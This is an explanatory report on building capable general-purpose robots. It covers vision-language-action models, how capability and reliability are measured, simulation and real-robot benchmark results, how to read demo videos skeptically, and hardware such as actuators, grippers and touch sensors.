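# Building capable general-purpose robots within a decade

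## What a general-purpose robot is and what it is made of

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many kinds of physical work in unfamiliar places, without anyone reprogramming it for each job. Most robots do only one job. According to Mulgan's *Robots are questions as well as answers* (2026), more than four million robots work in industry, and tens of millions more vacuum floors and mow lawns. *On the Horizon*, an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares the shift to general-purpose robots to the history of computers, which began as single-task devices and came to handle many tasks.

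A welding arm on a car production line repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. The arm often measures its own position and corrects small errors, but it has little else to work out. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that engineers design the factory and the robot together, so that every part arrives where and when the arm needs it, and a human supervisor steps in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Single-task robots perform very well under those conditions. O'Brien (2025), in *‘The question is really just how long it will take’*, notes that people and today's humanoids (robots with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs) struggle to match their speed and precision.

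A robot instructed to tidy a living room it has never entered has not been told where the toys are, how many there are, which basket they belong in, or that someone has moved a chair since the morning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) defines a motion as one physical movement, an action as a sequence of motions, such as picking something up, and a task as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. For the welding arm, a person has planned both the motions and the actions. A warehouse cart that steers around obstacles plans its own motions, but a person has still fixed the sequence of actions. The tidying robot has to plan the actions as well. Software does this planning, whatever the body looks like, so the same humanoid can replay a scripted dance with one program and attempt to tidy the living room with another.

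A video of a robot doing parkour is therefore weak evidence that it can do housework. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, names generalization as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Generalization here means working out how to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

### One cycle of sensing, deciding and moving

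Robotics textbooks describe a robot's work as a loop, which Gammelli and colleagues call See-Think-Act. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 runs this loop on a mobile manipulator, a robot that can both move around and handle objects. The robot cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025).

The robot first takes in images from its cameras, along with the angles of its joints, the position of its grippers, the height of its torso and the speed of its base. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* senses more, with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

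These readings and the person's instruction then go into the policy, the learned program that turns them into the robot's next movements. The policy here is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot data until it can turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Given "put away the dishes", the π0.5 model first generates a short label for the next step, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses that label and the current readings to produce an action chunk, a short run of future movements. The original instruction affects the arm only through the label, so good control of the hand does not help if the model picks the wrong step.

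Finally, the motors carry out the chunk. New images then show where the arm has moved and whether the plate has slipped, and the loop repeats. This feedback allows a robot to recover from its own mistakes, which it could not do if it were replaying a fixed recording.

In practice, a robot runs several loops at once, at different speeds. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a drone, the software updates its map of the surroundings about twice a second, plans a path ten times a second and corrects the flight 200 times a second. Figure's *Helix* describes a similar split in a humanoid, where a slower model interprets the scene and the instruction while a fast policy issues movements 200 times a second. The fast loop has to run on the robot itself, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, but the choice of actions tolerates more delay and could in theory run on a distant server.

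Latency is the delay between sensing something and acting on it. GAO gives the example of a robot asked to fetch a coffee. One model finds the cup, a second writes a plan and a third module moves the arm, and passing information between them takes time. Somebody may have taken the cup by the time the plan is ready.

A person can also control the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation, either to record training examples or to get a job done. Viewers can therefore learn little about a robot's policy from a video of it folding laundry unless its makers state who or what was choosing the movements.

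### When a robot counts as capable

Capability has four dimensions:

- Range of tasks: how many different kinds of physical work the robot can do.
- Range of places: how many homes, shops or workplaces it can work in, including ones where its developers collected no data.
- Reliability: the share of attempts in which it finishes the whole task without breaking anything or hurting anyone.
- Speed with little human help: how long the work takes, counting the time a person spends supervising, rescuing or driving the robot.

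A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that Generalist's GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, up from 64% for its predecessor, which is high reliability over a narrow range of work. Figure, the company behind Helix, instead tested its robots in many places. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots with no new training. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

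The scoring was strict. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that tidying a room meant putting away all of its 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. But the test covered only three chores (tidying, making a bed and folding towels), and Figure had trained the robots on all three elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them. The 56% therefore measures how well the robots work in unfamiliar homes, and is almost no evidence of how wide a range of tasks they can do.

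Even on familiar chores, a success rate of about 56% is well below what a household needs. At that rate, if failures are independent, a robot would complete three chores in a row less than one time in five. At 99%, a robot doing ten chores a day would fail at one roughly every ten days, which many owners could probably accept if the failures were harmless.

From here on, a capable robot is one that does most household and light industrial tasks, in places it has not seen, at near-human reliability and a useful speed, with only rare human help. Light industrial work covers jobs like packing, sorting, loading machines and simple assembly. Because the definition requires most tasks and not all, a capable robot could still be unable to rewire a house. A robot that is useful only for some tasks or places, or only with human help, is partly capable.

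Other sources define general-purpose robots differently, so two people can look at the same robot and disagree about whether general-purpose robots have arrived. McKinsey's *A leap in automation* requires only that a robot complete "diverse, unrelated tasks across different settings" and sets no threshold for reliability. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators, requires much more at the top level of its grading scheme: full autonomy, innovation and advanced social intelligence. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) ranks robots on a scale that starts with single-purpose machines.

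It may also make sense to grade generality and dependability on separate scales, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does. Its levels, T0 to T5, grade how well a robot's developers can justify trust in it. A robot with a very general model can stay at T1 or T2 if its monitoring and fallback behaviour are poor, while a narrow industrial system can support a claim to T4 within tight, well-tested limits. On the four dimensions above, too, a robot cannot make up for unreliability with breadth, or for narrowness with reliability.

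### The four parts

A general-purpose robot needs a good AI model, a good body, a fast onboard computer and responsive behaviour towards people. Without a good enough model, it can only repeat motions it already has, and it fails when a bed is slightly higher than expected. If the body is not good enough, the robot cannot carry out a correct decision, because the hand cannot hold a wet plate or the battery runs out halfway through the job. If the onboard computer is too slow, the robot acts on a scene that has already changed. A robot without responsive behaviour cannot take a correction, get out of someone's way or work out what "put that over there" refers to, so people cannot comfortably or safely share a room with it.

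*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) suggests that the last of these is more than an extra. It condenses 78 academic, industry and government documents into 16 robot capabilities in eight domains, one of which is interaction with people, covering both communication and physical collaboration. GAO adds the problem of failing safely. For example, a robot should never hold a heavy object in a way that would drop it on a bystander if the power were cut. Researchers told the agency that current work concentrates more on performance than on safe failure.

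The parts also depend on each other, so developers cannot perfect them one at a time. A robot with two rigid legs may need very complex software to cross rough ground. GAO describes an experimental robot, GOAT, that avoids much of this computation by changing shape, rolling downhill as a ball and driving on flat ground.

### Why handling things proved harder than reasoning

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Reasoning has proved easier to automate than perceiving and handling objects, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat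 in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for a very long time, and natural selection has made these skills so good that people do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is recent, and in his view it feels hard mainly because humans are new to it.

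The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the explanation and the rule. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that the apparent pattern comes from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, because these are boring, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because these see little progress. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which looks like a paradox. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning suddenly improved performance around 2012 and 2013.

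This objection seems right about forecasting. The paradox fairly describes what happened in the twentieth century, but it gives no reason to think physical skill must stay hard, and people who find it reassuring about jobs or safety have little basis for doing so.

Common sense and memory are also still partly unsolved in robots, so not all of today's failures are failures of handling. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot policies could pick up an object by a particular part. When the researchers stopped requiring the right part, the success rate roughly doubled, so the policies could often grasp the object but took hold of it in the wrong place. Another test required remembering which of two mugs was the correct one. When the researchers added a separate model that pointed to the mug, the success rate was nearly double that of picking a mug at random.

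Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can break "bring me the coffee" into sensible steps. But as GAO explains, a step like "pick up the cup" does not specify the precise movements or account for whether the cup is within reach or slipping because the grip is too weak. Text contains little of this detail. Video contains more, but the roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, warns that pictures of people doing things do not reveal their exact motions, and that reconstructing three dimensions from two is generally very hard.

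Scientific American also cites an estimate by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the largest language models. The figure counts raw visual input, much of it repetitive, so it indicates the scale of a child's experience better than it predicts how much data a robot would need. Still, it helps explain why developers turned to recording physical experience directly, through teleoperation and simulation.

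### From programmed arms to vision-language-action models

Robotic arms have worked in factories since the second half of the twentieth century. IEEE's *Intelligent robots* notes that the early ones followed fixed programmed paths. Promises of a household robot are almost as old. In the 1970s a New Jersey company, Quasar Industries, advertised one called Klatu that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. According to 爱范儿, it could do less than half of what the company advertised.

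Research humanoids followed, including Honda's ASIMO, unveiled in 2000, and NASA's Robonaut 2, the first humanoid in space. At the time, robot software was mostly a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and movement, each tailored to its task.

In 2023 Google DeepMind published RT-2, which introduced the term vision-language-action model. Its central idea was to apply knowledge from the web to robot control. OpenVLA, an open-source version of the approach, came out in 2024, and Physical Intelligence's π0 followed later that year. *MM-ABC* (2026) cites more recent models of this kind, including one from Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement.

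Developers had mostly tested VLAs in settings close to their training data, but the π0.5 model of April 2025 did cleaning jobs of 10 to 15 minutes in homes it had never seen. Its training data included only about 400 hours from mobile manipulators in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. These results suggest that a robot does not need to practise every chore in every kind of house.

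Li reports that by August 2026 Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, could attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The demonstration shows the model which of its existing skills to use; it is too short to teach grasping from nothing. Figure trained Helix 2.5, the model it tested in the 30 homes, from scratch on recordings of human behaviour. Its previous version had started from a model of images and text, the approach RT-2 had made standard. A version of Helix 2.5 trained on the same task data, but not on those recordings, succeeded in 9% of trials.

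## Testing whether a robot is capable

A robot's success rate depends partly on the rules of the test. Test designers must decide what will be new to the robot, whether to give partial credit, whether a trial fails if a human intervenes, how many trials to run, and who resets the scene between trials.

### Setting the rules

"Zero-shot" means without training on the particular thing in the test, so the term is clear only if the tester says which of the place, the objects and the task were new to the robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the company's model succeeded in 75% of trials in rooms and with objects it had not seen, but on four chores it had practised elsewhere. This measures how well its skills carry over to new places. The model also succeeded in 75% of trials on four new chores after training on an average of less than ten hours of examples of each, which measures how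 quickly it learns.

The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from StellarEdge AI, sets a stricter standard for zero-shot: the robot gets no demonstrations and no practice on the task beforehand, even with the objects arranged differently, and it has one attempt with no restart. The ban on restarts makes the test more like real work, where a robot that knocks over a glass has to continue from there because the scene can't be reset as it can in a simulator.

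Partial credit helps developers see which of two policies came closer when both fail a task. For this reason, Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for BEHAVIOR, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), ranks policies by the fraction of sub-goals they complete. But partial credit can also make a robot seem more capable than it is. In real-robot tests scored in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), π0.5 got a quarter of the way through the task in 85% of runs, halfway in 61% and three quarters of the way in 39%. It finished in only 17%, which is the figure that matters most to a prospective buyer.

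Figure counted any safety intervention as a failure in its 30-home trial. A looser rule could let a person free a stuck gripper so that the robot can continue, which may be reasonable if the robot will have similar help in use. The tester should then report how often people stepped in and for how long. Time limits also affect the success rate. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a system called RoboDawn saw one demonstration of each task, and its success rate rose from 31% to 47% when the limit went from 60 commands to 240.

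The person resetting the scene can also accidentally change the result, for example by putting a sock back where the robot grasped it last time. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, in which software overlays a picture of the intended layout on the live camera image and the evaluator moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score each recording independently under a double-blind protocol.

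### How errors add up, and how little ten trials show

Suppose tidying a room takes 14 pick-ups, and each one succeeds independently with probability *p*. The robot then tidies the whole room with probability *p*¹⁴, which is about 56% when *p* is 96%. To reach 99% for the room, *p* must be 0.99^(1/14), or about 99.93%, which means one failure in about 1,400 pick-ups instead of one in 25.

Real failures are not fully independent. For instance, poor lighting may spoil every grasp in one room and none in the next. A robot can also recover from mistakes. If it notices each failed pick-up and tries once more with the same 96% chance of success, its chance of tidying the room rises from 56% to about 98%. Developers may therefore gain more from teaching a robot to notice and fix its mistakes than from making each grasp slightly more reliable.

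The second calculation concerns the number of trials. Suppose one policy plugs in a charger in 9 of 10 trials and another in 4 of 10, as Yu, Liu and colleagues found in *ScaleVLA* (2026) when they compared a very large model with a small one. If the two policies were equally good, the 13 successes would fall at random among the 20 trials. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that exactly 9 successes go to the first policy is:

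C(10, 9) × C(10, 4) / C(20, 13) = 2,100 / 77,520 ≈ 0.027

An even more lopsided split, 10 against 3, adds about 0.002. Including equally lopsided results in favour of the other policy doubles the total, to about 0.06. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The larger model may well be better, but these trials don't establish that. If the same rates had held over 20 trials each (18 against 8), the p-value would have been about 0.002.

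It takes many trials to show that a robot is reliable. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To claim a success rate of at least 99% with the usual 95% confidence, a developer therefore needs about 300 successes in a row. The trials need to take place in many homes, since 300 trials in one kitchen mostly measure performance in that kitchen.

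### Simulation benchmarks

Tests in simulation are more often too similar to the training than too small. Sample size is rarely the main problem because a simulator can run thousands of trials and reset each one exactly.

LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm with a gripper, is the best-known case. Leading policies now score above 95% on it. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. Their benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. Models that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero under some of these changes. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood.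 It also still picked up the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

Larger models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. The biggest model that Yu and colleagues tested scored 96.1% on LIBERO and 45.1% on part of LIBERO-PRO. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time, such as a familiar object's destination. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 94.0% to 39.0%, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, and the rates of four other general policies fell to between 8% and 21%. The policies could often still grasp but went to the wrong object, and their success rates rose sharply when extra software guided the arm to the right one.

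RoboCasa365 has 365 tasks in more than 2,500 simulated kitchens. Its standard test uses 50 of the tasks: 18 simple tasks, 16 combinations of skills that appear in the training data and 16 combinations that do not. In July 2026 the best policy, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, succeeded in 57.4% of trials overall but only 32.1% on the unseen combinations. *Body and Soul* (2026) reported 57.5% in a re-run on 200 scenes, so the overall figure seems reliable.

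RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, covering generalization, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended instructions. It reports both a success rate and a score out of 100 that includes partial credit. On 4 August 2026, the leading score was only 20.23, with a success rate of 14.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). Gao, Zeng and colleagues report in *HexaShell* (2026) that by 30 October the leader had a score of 74.2 and a success rate of 68.9%. For comparison, expert human operators controlling the simulated arms through virtual reality had succeeded in 76% of trials.

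The table gives success rates. The last two columns are for HexaShell, the system that Gao and colleagues built and tested themselves.

| Benchmark | Best in July 2026 | Best other leaderboard entry, about 1 November | HexaShell without task notes | HexaShell with task notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | – | 53% | 78.3% | 96.7% |
| RoboCasa365, all tasks | 57.4% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
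| RoboCasa365, unseen combinations | 32.1% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| RoboDojo | 13.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 85.0% |

The jump on RoboDojo came mostly from agents, in which a general-purpose AI model operates the robot through software tools. HexaShell and the October leader are both agents, while the July leaders were policies that had learned from robot data. In HexaShell, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes short programs that find objects, measure their positions and move the arms. The tools matter a great deal, since the same model succeeded in only 22.5% of RoboDojo trials with the benchmark team's own interface. Learned policies have improved too. *EffectWAM* (2026) reports 34.0%.

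These scores are real progress, but they overstate how close a household robot is. The simulation pauses while HexaShell's model runs, so slow decisions don't lower its score. The task notes are each about a page of advice that Gao and colleagues drew from earlier runs of the same task, so a task with notes isn't unseen in the usual sense. With notes on which tile counted, success on one RoboDojo task based on mahjong rose from 0 of 30 trials to 30 of 30. Part of that gain came from learning the scoring rule. The 61.0% on unseen combinations without notes is therefore better evidence of generality than the 80.0% with them.

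The *Auriga Technical Report* supports a figure of around 60%. StellarEdge developed its tools on RoboDojo, froze them and then tested them on RoboCasa365, where the system succeeded in 57.5% of trials on unseen combinations. So two separate systems reached nearly twice July's best result without notes on the individual tasks.

StellarEdge also ran a test, possible only in a simulator, in which the model chose where each object should go and the simulator moved it there without using the arm. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76.2% of these trials, compared with 22.5% when it controlled the arm through the benchmark's standard interface. Most of its failures with the arm came from missed grasps, dropped objects and collisions, and far fewer from misunderstanding the task.

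### Tests on real robots

Scores on real robots are much lower when outsiders set the tasks. RoboDojo also has 18 physical tasks on three types of two-armed robot, with ten trials of each. In July 2026 the best of ten policies, π0.5, finished 12.8% of its trials. Human operators controlling the same arms finished all of theirs, so the arms and grippers did not hold the policies back.

Gao and colleagues report a much higher figure for HexaShell, 76 successes in 90 trials on real arms. But they chose the nine tasks themselves, most of which involved blocks or other simple objects, and an AI model judged whether each trial succeeded. The result shows the approach works outside simulation, but it isn't comparable with the RoboDojo figure.

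Independent tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that evaluating a robot, unlike evaluating a chatbot, requires either large-scale simulation or actual hardware. Laboratories can share the cost by dividing the work. In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities compare pairs of policies on their own robots, and the results are combined into a ranking like the one used in chess. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in its RoboLab simulator as in RoboArena. This suggests that simulation is useful for choosing between policies, though even an accurate ranking does not show how often the top-ranked policy would succeed in a real home.

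Public leaderboards also attract cheating. In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, said that the maintainers had seen evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. RoboDojo's organisers check entries on hidden layouts and require teams to release their model, code and videos before a result counts as verified. RoboChallenge, another real-robot benchmark, also publishes its videos, so PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) could score the same runs again by a different method. Comparing numbers from different papers still requires care. Ai2's *Unified evaluation results for Vision-Language-Action models across robot simulation benchmarks* warns that test procedures vary even within a single benchmark.

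### The humanoid olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged developers to get robots to complete 15 everyday tasks, such as opening a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. He intended the tasks to be beyond what robots could then do. Most need strong fingers, a sense of touch or precision, which robots trained on human demonstrations usually lacked. An entry had to be an uncut video at normal speed, with the robot working autonomously and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

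Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. It had no force sensors and relied entirely on cameras, including ones on its wrists that showed how objects bent and squashed in its grip. Holson had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

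This is good evidence of dexterity but weak evidence of generality. People had controlled the robot through each task hundreds of times to produce its training data, and a single success was enough for a medal. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Athletic contests are even weaker evidence. *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (Nature, 2026) reports that humanoids at an August 2026 contest broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

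### Reading a demonstration video

Most people judge robots from videos that the manufacturers release, and a video can mislead even when every frame is genuine.

Hidden teleoperation is the hardest trick to spot. The company should say who or what controlled each part of the robot throughout the video, including during any walking or recovery from mistakes. It should call the robot autonomous only if nobody was controlling its movements or choosing what it did next.

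Developers can also film many attempts and release the best. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Viewers should ask how many attempts the team made and whether it will release all of them. Holson's rules did not limit the number of attempts, so an entrant could keep filming until the robot succeeded.

Speeded-up footage makes a slow robot look practical. At ten times normal speed, a chore that takes ten minutes appears to take one. A label such as "10x" is accurate but easy to miss, and cuts can remove long pauses. Running water or a person moving in the background gives some idea of the true speed, but it is better to ask for the uncut video and the total time, including any time people spent helping.

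Finally, the robot may have practised in the same room for weeks. Viewers should ask whether the training data included that room, those objects or that exact task. In a more convincing demonstration, someone outside the company would pick the home and the objects on the day, and the company would report every attempt.

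## Building the body, from joints to batteries

A robot's body limits what even a perfect policy could do with it. Designers usually choose the overall shape first, because it determines how many joints they need, how much energy the robot uses and which rooms it can enter.

### Legs or wheels

The main case for the human form is that people built stairs, door handles, shelves and tools to suit their own bodies. A robot with similar reach and hands could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Developers also hope to transfer skills to humanoids directly from videos of people, because a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does. A humanoid can also use the rest of its body when its hands are full. In a demonstration by Figure, a robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted a dishwasher door with its foot.

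But legs need extra motors, and a legged robot uses energy constantly to balance. A two-legged robot also falls over if its power fails, whereas a wheeled one stays where it is. Benjie Holson, who devised the humanoid olympics, told Scientific American that he favours "centaur" robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), predicts that machines sold as humanoids will increasingly have wheels, and that many will have simple grippers. Both men work at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

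Legs would justify their cost if they reliably let robots go where wheels can't. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' best humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved". Robots don't need legs to get through doors, though. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a robot on a mobile base opened a self-closing door and held it open while passing through.

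Wheels therefore seem the better choice for now in warehouses, factories and single-storey homes. A house with stairs needs a robot that can climb, or one robot per floor. The human form may be too limited for some jobs. FedEx's chief executive, quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, suggested that a robot for loading trucks might need extra elbows.

### How a joint works

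An actuator is the motor, gearing and electronics that move one joint. In the motor, current flows through coils of wire close to permanent magnets, and the magnetic force turns the rotor. The turning force, or torque, is roughly proportional to the current. Small motors work best at thousands of turns a minute with little torque. A knee or shoulder needs high torque at low speed, so designers put a reduction gear between the motor and the joint.

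With a gear ratio of N, the joint gets N times the motor's torque, minus friction losses, at 1/N of the motor's speed. Suppose a motor produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 turns a minute. A 50:1 gear converts this to almost 50 newton-metres at 60 turns a minute, and an 8:1 gear to almost 8 newton-metres at 375.

High gearing also makes the limb hard to push. Anything that bumps into it has to spin the motor backwards through the gear, and the rotor's inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 50:1 gear resists a push like a 1 kg mass fixed 50 cm from the joint. Behind an 8:1 gear, it resists like the same mass at 8 cm. Friction in the gear also masks small contact forces that would otherwise change the motor's current.

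Many legged robots therefore use quasi-direct-drive actuators, which combine a strong motor with low gearing. Sangbae Kim of MIT pioneered them in his Cheetah robots. In these actuators, current tracks force so closely that the motor also works as a force sensor. They also survive knocks. Kim told Quanta Magazine that robots with conventional motors broke when a policy learned by trial and error made a mistake in the real world.

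The drawback of low gearing is heat, which rises with the square of the current. To hold the same load through an 8:1 gear instead of a 50:1 gear, the same motor needs 6.25 times the current and gives off about 39 times the heat. For joints that carry heavy loads for long periods, designers have to fit a bigger motor or accept higher gearing.

There are several ways to build the gearing:

- Planetary gears, in which small gears circle a central one, are cheap and tough, but usually have some play between the teeth.
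- Strain wave gears use a thin, flexible toothed cup to get a high ratio with almost no play, but the cup flexes constantly and can crack.
- Roller screws turn rotation into a straight push, a bit like a muscle. Threaded rollers spread the load over many points of contact, which makes them strong but requires precise machining.

Each joint also needs an encoder to measure its angle. Some have a separate torque sensor, which helps where high gearing makes it hard to estimate force from the motor's current.

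The robot can use these measurements to control how hard it pushes as well as where it moves. The classic method is to make the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

force = stiffness × position error + damping × speed error

Kuindersma gives the example of writing on a whiteboard, where the imaginary spring should be soft towards the board and stiff along its surface. If the robot misjudges the board's position by 1 cm, it presses the pen with 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple, when the stiffness towards the board is 200 newtons per metre. At 20,000 newtons per metre, it would try to press with 200 newtons and crush the tip.

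Most vision-language-action models output positions and leave forces to the lower control layers. Moving slowly partly makes up for the models' lack of force commands, which is one reason Boston Dynamics' Atlas is so slow when it handles car parts. Kuindersma doesn't think every useful task needs force control, but he doesn't expect useful autonomous humanoids to work with position control alone.

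### How long joints last

Gear teeth, bearings and seals wear with use, lubricant breaks down, and cables that cross a joint eventually crack from bending. Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarises a November 2026 report in The Economist.

A joint that bends once every three seconds for 16 hours a day makes 19,200 bends a day and would reach 20 million in a little under three years. At four hours a day, which may be closer to household use, it would last more than 11 years.

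A robot is less durable than its individual joints. Suppose each joint has a 99% chance of reaching its rated life, and failures are independent. A body with 28 joints has a 75% chance of reaching that life without a single failure. Adding two hands with 22 joints each brings the total to 72 and lowers the chance to 48%. This is a good reason to make joints easy to replace and to avoid adding fingers that the work doesn't need.

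### Grippers and fingers

Engineers describe a hand's complexity by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. A standard gripper has one, because its two jaws only open and close. A human hand has more than 20. *T-Rex* (2026) used Sharpa Wave robot hands, which have 22 each.

Fitting that many motors into a hand is difficult. One solution is to put them in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human tendons do. This keeps the fingers slim and light, but the cables stretch, fray and rub, so the software tracks the fingertips less accurately. The alternative is to put small motors in the hand and connect them to the joints through gears. This makes the fingers easier to control precisely, but it adds bulk, and small motors are weak and heat up quickly. Some designs use fewer motors by linking several joints in a finger so that they bend together.

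Industry has mostly avoided robots with jointed fingers. Brooks notes that two-jaw grippers date from the mid-1960s and remain the most common robot hand, and that the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are the other standard choice, and companies have changed their packaging to suit them. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

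Plain grippers can do more than their shape suggests. Physical Intelligence used them to turn a sock inside out, spread peanut butter and use a key. The robot physically couldn't do two of Holson's hardest tasks, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. A narrower gripper would solve the first problem, so only the orange task gives much reason to build fingers.

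Hands typically fail in ways that a camera on the robot's head can't see, because the fingers hide the object as it slips or turns in the grip. For *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), Yang, Tangri and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute tested a robot on wiping a whiteboard. With no touch sensors or wrist camera, the robot picked up the eraser in 23 of 60 trials and finished the job in 13. With touch sensors, it picked up the eraser in 48 trials and finished in 43.

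Robots can sense what is happening inside their grip in two main ways. A camera on the wrist or palm gives a rough idea of the force, as it did in the humanoid olympics. Touch sensors measure contact directly. Some are thin pads whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, while others use a tiny camera behind a soft gel surface. Figure's humanoid, Figure 03, combines hand cameras with touch sensors. Its fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, enough to feel a paperclip. The company has shown the robot taking a single pill from a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe, but hasn't published success rates for these tasks.

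Holson describes touch sensors as much less developed than cameras, more expensive, and more delicate. Readings also vary from one sensor to another. Yang and colleagues found that replacing one of their low-cost pads changed the baseline reading, which causes problems for a policy trained on the old pad.

### Brooks's argument that dexterity requires touch

Brooks argues that robots can't learn dexterity from any amount of video alone. Before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, engineers had to convert the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech software splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image software keeps neighbouring pixels together and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Language models break text into words and parts of words.

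These methods built on long experience of recording and replaying sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has comparable technology for touch. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on videos of human hands, as Figure and Tesla do, are collecting the wrong data.

He argues that people depend heavily on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types of receptor respond differently to steady pressure, changes in pressure and the size of the area touched.

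Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy maps what the robot senses now to what it does next, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks's forecasts are correspondingly pessimistic. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept his older forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. The two forecasts are compatible because a robot hand can be useful and on sale while being much worse than a person's.

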